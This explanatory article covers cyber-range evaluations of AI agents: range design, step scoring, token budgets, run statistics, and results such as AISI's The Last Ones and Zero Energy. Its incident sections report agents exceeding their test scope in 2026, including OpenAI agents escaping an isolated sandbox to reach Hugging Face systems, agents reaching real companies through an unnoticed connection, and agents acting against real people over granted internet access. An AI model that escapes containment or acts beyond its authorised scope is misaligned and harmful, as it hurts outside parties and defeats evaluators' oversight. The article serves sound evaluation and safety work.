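# Cyber-range evaluations of AI agents and the handling of incidents during testing

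## What a cyber range is and why AI agents are tested in one

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise attacks and defences without affecting real systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, an undated leaflet from the US standards body, describes a range as a copy of an organisation's local network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages and email. The leaflet lists only human users, from students and teachers to police and incident handlers.

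More recently, evaluators have begun using cyber ranges to test how far AI agents can carry an attack on their own. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, and acts over many steps towards a goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute began with chat questions, moved on to short exercises and then built ranges as the models improved. In 2026, several developers and evaluators found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during tests.

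### A network of three machines

Suppose an evaluator invents a small firm, Larkfield Seeds, and builds its network out of three virtual machines: a reception desktop, a print server and a records server. The records server holds a text file containing a random string, called the flag. The agent starts on the desktop with instructions to find the flag and submit it.

The language model in the agent only produces text. A program around it executes each command the model writes on the desktop and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command. This loop continues until the agent submits the flag, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text the evaluator allows it to process and produce. Each attempt is called a run, and its record, called the transcript, contains the agent's messages, recorded reasoning, tool calls and their results.

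In a successful run, the agent looks through the desktop's files and finds an old note with a staff password. It first uses the password to log in to the print server, but finds nothing useful there. It then goes back, logs in to the records server with the same password and reads the flag.

The evaluator could have split the same material into two capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises that a player wins by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. In the first, the agent would have to find a password on the desktop. In the second, it would be given the password and the address of the records server and would have to retrieve the flag. An agent might pass both tasks and still fail on the whole network, where it must also decide whether to look for a password, which machine to try it on, and what to do after the print server turns out to be a dead end.

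Tasks and ranges differ more in size than in kind. Even in the capture-the-flag challenges described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, the flag is on a different machine and the instructions prescribe no method. AISI uses the same software package, Inspect Cyber, for both simple capture-the-flag tasks and large ranges.

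### What a long chain measures

Two agents that score almost the same on single tasks can score very differently on a range, because a range requires a long chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes a chain of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, it completes two steps 90% of the time and thirty steps about 21% of the time. At $p = 0.99$, it completes thirty steps about 74% of the time.

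Real runs can go better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent that notices a failed step and tries another way does better, while one that links the password to the wrong machine does worse, because the mistake affects everything it does afterwards. Both effects show up in a range but not in a set of separate tasks.

Irregular, a private company that builds cyber tests for AI developers, makes this case at length. Its *CyScenarioBench* distinguishes single tasks from paths of several steps, and both from full campaigns with more than one possible route. Irregular wants to measure skills such as working out which credentials open which hosts, choosing between going deeper and moving on, and recovering from the agent's own errors. It reports that models commonly do well on the individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence. Because Irregular sells the kind of test it argues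 for, independent results are worth having.

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared several types of test. They found about 70% success on questions of security knowledge, but 20–40% in contests where agents had to attack and defend over many steps. This gap is only weak evidence that chaining steps together is difficult, because the contests also required agents to operate live systems rather than answer questions.

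*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the amount of help on the same networks. It has eight company-like ranges with 156 internal machines, and prompts at three levels of detail. The first level gives only the address of the entry point, the second adds the layout of the network, and the third adds known weaknesses and hints. The best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the coding agent Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading from one machine to others, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. This suggests that it failed some tasks because it didn't know where to go. But more than half the tasks stayed unsolved even with the hints, so execution was a problem too.

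These figures date from June 2026 and quickly became outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, devised experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems. Long chains of steps no longer reliably stop the strongest agents, at least on a range with nobody defending it.

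AISI had moved to ranges because short exercises were becoming inadequate tests of what models could do. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI pointed out that such tasks still test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. The institute responded first with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should also include active defenders.

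### Who runs the tests, and what they decide with them

Developers test their own models. Anthropic began in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and it has added harder tests since. It also brings in outside partners, including Irregular, for scenarios more varied than it could build alone. Irregular states in *Introducing SOLVE+* that leading AI laboratories have used its earlier system for scoring difficulty for 18 months.

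Government institutes form another group. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes that AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. As a trusted partner, AISI can have some of the models' protections switched off. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. Both work with other organizations. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. University groups, such as the Fudan University group behind AgentCyberRange, publish their ranges, which lets others repeat the tests. Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training.

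Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, and who gets access to its cyber skills. AISI's researchers judged that the Zero Energy results supported placing both Astra models at OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's statement that the public version has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check to use its cyber functions.

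The earlier a range result arrives, the more it can influence the release decision. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. That left days at most for a surprising result to change anything before release. Filters and access are easier to adjust after a launch than the release decision itself.

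Organisations with networks to defend are also an audience for the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after Zero Energy, the NCSC urged them to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet and to deal with weaknesses within hours.

### Inside and outside the test

At Larkfield Seeds, the evaluator authorises the agent to use the desktop and attack the two servers. The systems and methods that the evaluator allows are called the scope. The three machines sit in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A developer normally also places a cyber classifier between the model and its users to detect and block harmful cyber requests or outputs.

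Any action outside the scope is unsanctioned, whether or not it does harm. An incident is an event in testing that affected, or could have affected, people or systems outside the test. One often occurs without the other. For example, if the evaluator adds a fourth simulated machine and declares it off limits, but the agent attacks it, the action is unsanctioned but puts nobody outside the sandbox at risk.

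An action is "unsanctioned" if the evaluator did not authorise it, even if the agent was never told it was off limits. In the AISI tests that led to an incident in July 2026, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which cites the institute's technical report. In the Anthropic runs that reached real companies, the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. Breaching an unstated limit is weaker evidence about an agent than breaching a stated one.

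An agent can come to act on the outside world in three quite different situations, and the Larkfield network can show each of them.

In one case, the evaluator gives the desktop an internet connection so that the agent can download tools, and the agent uses it to send a deceptive message to a real programmer. The evaluator allowed more access than downloading tools required, so the agent could send the message without any barrier failing.

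In another case, the evaluator believes the network is sealed and tells the agent so, but a wrong setting has left a connection to the outside open without anyone knowing. The agent comes across a real seed company and, relying on the false statement in its instructions, treats it as part of the exercise.

The remaining situation is a break in isolation, in which the evaluator has sealed the network but the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and escapes through it.

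All three incidents happened in 2026. AISI had granted the access that its agents misused. Anthropic's agents used a connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew was open. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* specifies that the institute's agents had not escaped their sandbox. This distinction affects the remedy, because a stronger sandbox would not have blocked access that the evaluator had granted on purpose, and narrower permissions do not help when the evaluator is wrong about which connections exist.

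### Testing a capability that nobody has measured yet

To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator has to remove restrictions on it. If the cyber classifier is on, a failed run might mean that the model lacked the skill or only that the classifier stopped it. So AISI had classifiers disabled and, in its July tests, also gave models internet access, since a human attacker would have it. Developers do much the same before release, when they know least about the model. The evaluator must therefore decide how strong to make the containment before the test shows how strong it needs to be. Anthropic says that running without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

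Forecasts are a poor substitute for the missing measurement. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Models solved it the first time the institute tried them. If specialists can misjudge an agent's chances against a network they designed themselves, their estimate of its chances against the sandbox should be treated with similar caution. Judgements also become outdated as capabilities advance. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that view quickly enough.

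Models under test usually keep some protection. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers or the monitoring that accompanies a public release, but they kept their safety training, which is meant to make a model decline harmful acts. AISI had been unsure whether models with such training also needed explicit instructions to leave real people alone, and the July runs showed that the training alone was not enough.

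One response is to cut the internet connection. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and it monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The offline test still showed a large jump in skill, which suggests that evaluators can give up some realism and still measure skill. However, AISI's review missed a misconfigured router that gave the agents more access to the simulated company's internal systems than the designers intended. The extra access led only to other simulated machines, but the evaluators had not known about it despite spending months preparing the range.

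Stopping the tests also has a drawback, because a developer with a new model must then choose its safeguards on older or weaker evidence. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

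## How a range is built and scored

Designing a range starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they already have and what obstacles they face. In AISI's first two ranges, the attacker is already inside the company's network and nobody is watching for intruders. The same machines could make a much harder range under another threat model, for instance if the agent had to break in from outside or lost points for setting off an alarm.

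### From a threat model to a working range

To make Larkfield Seeds more like a real range, the evaluator would next divide its network into subnets, as companies often do. Machines in a subnet can reach one another directly but have limited access to everything else. Suppose the desktop is in one subnet, the records server is in another, and only the print server connects to both. An agent that finds the staff password on the desktop now has to log in to the print server, previously a dead end, before it can reach the records server.

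The evaluator then plants weaknesses, such as a reused password or an outdated program, so that exploiting each one lets the attacker reach the next. The route through them is called the attack path. Designers choose points along it that they can check, such as a login on a particular machine, and call these steps. Irregular lays out its scenarios as attack trees, which show what must already be true before each action can work. A tree suits a scenario with several possible routes better than a numbered list does.

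Most machines in a real company don't help an attacker get any further, and a range without such machines would make the attack route obvious. Liu and colleagues put only 43 of AgentCyberRange's 156 machines on an attack path and made the other 113 decoys. Agents used up much of their effort on decoys that had no weakness to exploit.

Designers also decide where the agent starts and what it has to work with. In AgentCyberRange, it gets the addresses of the entry points and a machine loaded with common security tools and short instructions for using them. The program around the model also affects the result. A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a compaction tool that AISI used in long attempts at separate tasks to help models keep track of more of their history. Without such a tool, an agent might lose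 a password it found hours earlier and fail for a reason that has little to do with hacking. In contests where agents attack and defend at once, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match between model and agent program could change results by a factor of up to 2.6.

A stuck agent can keep trying indefinitely, so the evaluator needs a stopping rule. AISI limits the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues limit each run to 500 rounds of the agent's command loop and two hours, though the agent may stop earlier if it thinks it has finished. Their software also records why each run ended, which distinguishes runs cut off by a lost connection to the model from runs in which the agent failed.

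Evaluators have to restore the network to its original state between runs, or the next agent will be able to use access that the last one opened. AgentCyberRange gives each run its own copy of the network and deletes it afterwards. But a reset only restores systems the evaluator controls. AISI reports that in its July 2026 tests, which allowed internet access, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those runs were not independent, even though each had its own sandbox.

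Someone has to check that the intended route works from end to end before a range can produce a usable score. If one planted weakness can't be exploited, every agent will stop at the same step, and the evaluator may mistake a fault in the range for a limit of the models. After the July incident, in which some task prompts were wrong, AISI said it was adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Evaluators need to check the route again after each change to the network, because a repair to one machine can close the path through another.

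### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges differ considerably in how finely they divide an attack into steps. The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, and its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, and has only seven steps. SpecterOps, the security company that worked with AISI on both, sells ranges of this kind, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking it for helping to design and build them.

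Cooling Tower has only seven steps, so an agent can make a lot of progress that doesn't count toward its score. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The range also requires attacking ordinary IT systems, and an agent that can't do that never gets to show whether it could attack the industrial equipment. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April 2026, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the IT sections.

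AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to complete The Last Ones so that readers can judge how much work the path involves. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its March 2026 paper, puts the time at 14 hours. The Mythos Preview evaluation, a month later, puts it at 20 hours and gives no reason for the difference. The range may have changed, or the same range may have been estimated again. In either case, an agent's progress in hours should be divided by the total from the same estimate. Six hours' worth of work by the March estimate is therefore 43% of the 14-hour total, and dividing it by 20 would be wrong.

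Both numbers are estimates, and AISI's work on its separate, smaller tasks shows how uncertain such estimates can be. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of those tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. Even the measured times depend on which experts did the tasks, and only a few people attempted the longest ones. AISI leaves its ranges out of its calculations of how fast task length is growing because two ranges are too few to fit a trend.

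### What the March 2026 paper found

The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o) and February 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before at the same budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers did not see the gains level off. AISI stresses that the person running the agent needs no particular technical skill to use the extra tokens.

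On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. They were still the first models to complete any steps reliably.

These averages rest on few runs. The chart in AISI's April evaluation shows seven models that match the paper's span, along with two newer ones, and its caption gives the number of runs behind each of the seven lines:

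| Model | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |

For four of the models, the average at 100 million tokens comes from five runs. One unusually good run can move that average by a step or more, so a one-step gap between two models at that budget could easily be luck. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps is far too large to explain this way.

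The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which AISI equates to roughly 6 of the 14 hours (43%). On these figures, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each of the 22 completed steps and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Later steps therefore probably take much more work than early ones, and an average step count makes an agent look closer to the end than it is.

### What a larger budget buys

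AISI calls the relation between budget and score log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of steps. If $s$ is the mean score at 10 million tokens and $g$ is the gain from a tenfold increase, the score at a budget of $T$ million tokens is

$$s + g \cdot \log_{10}(T/10)$$

Take a model that starts at 9.8 steps and gets the full 59% gain, so that $g$ is about 5.8. Each doubling of the budget then adds about 1.7 steps. The model reaches 11.5 steps at 20 million tokens, 13.3 at 40 million, 15.0 at 80 million and 15.6 at 100 million. The first doubling costs 10 million extra tokens and the third costs 40 million, for the same gain. (Opus 4.6 in fact averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens in the April evaluation, so the example is close to a real case.)

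If the same trend line held, the model would need nearly 70 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. That extrapolation shows that a bigger token budget is a poor substitute for a better model, though the figure shouldn't be taken literally. Mythos Preview finished the range within 100 million tokens in three of its first ten attempts.

Too small a token budget can still hide what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model it had tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million and counted only complete attacks would have scored every model zero. On its separate tasks, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks roughly 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks 14 hours long with 50 million. The trend of improvement among models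 from the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

AISI therefore argues for reporting a curve over many budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the last value is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing many budgets seems right for an evaluator who wants to know the worst case, though it costs more to run. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week of work.

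Evaluators can also use cost to decide how many tokens to allow. On separate tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $20 per success, and one that succeeds once in twenty runs costs $200. AISI expects cost per success to fall at first as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits an evaluator estimating what an attack would cost someone trying to spend as little as possible. It is less suitable for finding the most a model can do, since a well-funded attacker could spend more.

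### Four scores for the same runs

Suppose two agents each make five attempts at a range with ten steps. Agent A completes 10, 10, 2, 2 and 1 steps, and Agent B completes 8, 8, 8, 8 and 7.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full completion | 2 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Mean steps | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Furthest step in any run | 10 | 8 |
| Success within five attempts | yes | no |

B is well ahead on mean steps, and A is well ahead on the other three measures. Which agent is more worrying again depends on the threat model. If an attacker can retry without being noticed, A is the greater danger because the attacker needs only one complete run. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, A's three poor runs make it much less dangerous. B is worrying for a different reason, because an agent that stops near the same place each time may need only one more skill to finish every run.

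If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time therefore has a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts. On a single range, the agent with the higher $p$ also scores higher on this measure, but averaging over several ranges can reverse the order. For example, suppose Agent C completes one range 90% of the time and another never, while Agent D completes each of them 40% of the time. C has the higher average on a single attempt, at 45% against 40%. With five attempts per range, D averages 92%, while C averages only about 50% because it never completes the second range.

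AgentCyberRange shows a reversal of this kind, although small numbers probably explain much of it. On a single attempt without hints, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved 17.1% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 12.2%. Averaged over three attempts, Opus 4.7 led by 15.0% to 11.4%, and it also led when one success in three was enough. The percentages are consistent with 41 scored items, which would make GLM-5.1's single-attempt lead two items. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. Excluding them is right for measuring skill, but an estimate of what a criminal would get out of the model as sold should count them as failures.

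### When an agent takes another route

Designers can't foresee every way through a network. Suppose the Larkfield range has four steps: find the password, log in to the print server, reach the records server and read the flag. An agent discovers a fault the evaluator missed and reads the flag straight from the desktop. Its run counts as a full completion and its furthest step is the fourth, but a count of completed steps gives it one out of four. If the evaluator also credits the three skipped steps, the average step count no longer shows which skills the agent used.

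On The Last Ones, the choice of scoring rule may not matter much. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints on a largely sequential path, so an agent can rarely reach a late step without completing the earlier ones. Published results use two wordings, which are equivalent only if agents skip no steps. AISI gives the average number of steps completed, while CAISI (2026), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported jointly with AISI that the Chinese model Kimi K3 "reached step 17" on average.

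AgentCyberRange avoids most of the problem by scoring machines instead of steps. The agent proves that it controls a machine by writing a file there. For tasks that require administrator rights, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can change. The scoring software checks for these files at intervals and needs no information about how the agent got in. The rules exclude one kind of shortcut by not counting files placed through the software that hosts the simulated machines.

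The project's separate test on web applications is stricter about which routes count. Its scoring software checks both that an attack worked and that it used a weakness on the designers' list. Agents also found real weaknesses that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a widely used program for AI image workflows. The researchers had to confirm these by hand and kept them out of the main score. They concede that their automatic checks may undercount partial progress and valid alternative routes. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous an agent is should also read the transcripts of failed runs, because some may be successes that the scoring missed.

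### Two openly described designs

Liu and colleagues criticise The Last Ones because outsiders can't inspect it. They published the set-ups and scoring software for their own eight ranges, which six senior security experts helped build. Each range has 15 to 23 machines spread over three to seven subnets, and only a few of those machines link one subnet to the next. Some ranges restart machines during the run, so the agent has to find a way to keep its access. Others run antivirus software or include a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour. The Last Ones has no such restarts or defences.

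According to the published prompt, the agent may install further software because the "network is up". The paper, however, describes the environments as isolated and the agents as restricted to the test's own targets. Both can be true if the connection leads only to a repository of approved software, but neither a reader nor an agent can tell from the prompt what the connection could reach.

CAIBench saves effort by taking its ten ranges, which contain 14 challenges in total, from public collections of practice machines. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues say the ranges evaluate skills including network defence and incident response, but most of the techniques they list are for attacking. A few ranges involve examining captured network traffic or the traces of an attack, so the overall score combines performance on attack and investigation.

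Because these ranges come from public sources, others can easily reuse them, but a model may have read solutions to them during training. GPT-5 scored 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model alias1 each scored 50%, and alias0 scored 30%. If the percentages count ranges, GPT-5 led by only one range. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both alias models, and this is another reason not to read much into the order.

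CAIBench's contests between agents reward balancing attack against defence, which a pure attack range can't do. An agent earns 100 points for taking an ordinary user's flag, 200 for an administrator's, and 13 per round for keeping its own services running, with penalties when they fail. But the total depends heavily on the chosen weights, and a middling score could come from a good attacker that neglects its own machines or a careful defender that attacks badly.

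### Lessons from the joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents run jointly by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants wanted to find out which testing methods work, and treated the models' scores as secondary. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cybersecurity.

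Agents in the fraud and leakage strand used simulated tools. In some existing test sets, a language model invented each tool's reply, so the same action could produce different results. The organisers instead wrote fixed tools by hand, accepting some loss of realism. They also valued simulated tools because they can't affect the real world. Ranges mostly avoid inconsistent replies because real software produces them. This is more realistic but introduces other problems. The report on the cybersecurity strand has separate appendices on prompt variations and virtual machine bugs, both of which can change a score even when the model stays the same.

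Seah and colleagues also had two language models and human reviewers judge the whole record of each run, including the reasoning before each tool call, rather than just the final answer. The reviewers could mark a run as not assessable when a technical failure made it impossible to tell how the agent would have behaved. Range evaluators need a similar category, because a run cut short by a broken machine is not evidence of how skilled the agent is.

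The exercise measured how often a model acting as judge disagreed with the humans, but only on pass or fail. If a human found that an agent had carried out part of a harmful task and the model found that it had carried out all of it, both verdicts were "fail" and counted as agreement. The equivalent for a range would be to score an agent that stopped at step 3 the same as one that stopped at step 31. Automatic checks can distinguish those two, but they are less useful for judging whether an agent stayed within its scope, because a file on a captured machine shows that the agent got there but not what else it did on the way.

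## What a range result shows about real attacks

When AISI published its March 2026 paper, no model had finished The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. By December, models had finished both, along with the much harder Zero Energy. Nobody was defending any of these networks, so it is much less certain whether agents could do the same to a company with a security team.

### Scores from April to December 2026

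AISI published the first result for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI updated both results in May. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the July figures, and Mathur gives the run counts for December.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% interval |
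| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Late April or early May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
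| July | Best closed model in earlier tests | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. The first completions came in May, a little later than for The Last Ones, from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI points out that capability can jump between checkpoints without a new model release. Safeguards chosen for one checkpoint may therefore be too weak for the next.

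The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones is more informative than the number of complete runs alone. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts GPT-5.5 at about the same level. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, averaged 17. But complete runs raise these averages. Without its three complete runs, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, and without its single complete run, Kimi K3 averaged about 15. Most of the five-step gap between the two models comes from Mythos Preview finishing more often.

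By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, which left little room on the range to tell better models apart. Zero Energy had the same problem the first time AISI used it, because both Astra models completed it every time and differed only in speed and cost. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

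### How little ten runs settle

The intervals in the table use a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. It gives the true completion rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, assuming that the runs are independent. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

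where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three completions in ten give limits of 11% and 60%. On this evidence, the first version of Mythos Preview might finish The Last Ones one time in nine, or more than half the time.

Six completions in ten runs gives an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine completions over 20 runs would still split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones don't establish that. GPT-5.5's move from two completions to three could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between Kimi K3's one completion and the best closed model's seven, because by the same calculation a split at least that uneven would occur only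 about 2% of the time.

Running the test 100 times would narrow the interval to 22–40% if the agent completed it 30 times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A hundred such runs would cost about $8,500 in tokens, plus staff time and hosting. The token cost seems cheap for a number that may influence a release decision.

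However, no number of repeated runs on one network can show how an agent would do on another. A chart in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completing The Last Ones on average but failing every attempt at Zero Energy. Anyone who took its score on the easier range as a measure of its general ability to take over company networks would have greatly overestimated how it would do on the harder one.

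AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of single tasks. When GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI also could not tell from the progress curve whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer keep a long plan going. The difference matters to a criminal using the model, because a human operator could supply the plan, or another tool might supply the missing skill.

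### What the ranges leave out and what they give away

The Last Ones does not penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm, so the agent doesn't need to avoid detection. At Larkfield Seeds, the agent could try the staff password on every machine until it worked. In a real company, a few failed logins might lock the account or prompt a call from the security team.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step range in 60% of runs, and defenders on a similar real network have a 1% chance of catching and stopping it at each step. The agent would get through all the steps undetected 72% of the time, so its completion rate would fall to about 43%. With a 5% chance of detection per step, the rate would fall to about 12%. AISI did not measure detection on The Last Ones, so the published scores can't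 show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

The range also starts the agent inside the network, gives it a definite goal and guarantees that a route to that goal exists. An attacker on a real network may spend days on a route that leads nowhere. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, vulnerable and weakly defended networks where someone has already given the model access.

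Zero Energy has no planted route, which removes some of these advantages. It has automated endpoint protection, which watches individual machines for signs of attack, but nobody responded to its warnings. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well inside its virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. As Help Net Security explains, the misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over outward-facing machines, so the runs show little about breaking in from outside.

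Some of the missing features would have made the attack easier. Zero Energy has no ordinary users and no forgotten old systems. Real employees may notice something odd and report it, but they also reuse passwords and open deceptive emails, and old systems are often the weakest part of a network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC believes the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both statements can be true because many companies have neither a network as secure as Zero Energy's nor a capable security team.

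### What changes when somebody defends

A few studies have tested agents on networks that respond to attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues first ran an attacking agent on static networks, where nothing changed unless the attacker changed it. The agent captured all five flags in a commercial practice lab in 77 minutes and 52% of the flags in a larger lab with 15 machines. On MHBench, a public set of simulated networks, it captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. In every scenario they tried from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients, the agent took over the system that manages accounts and machines.

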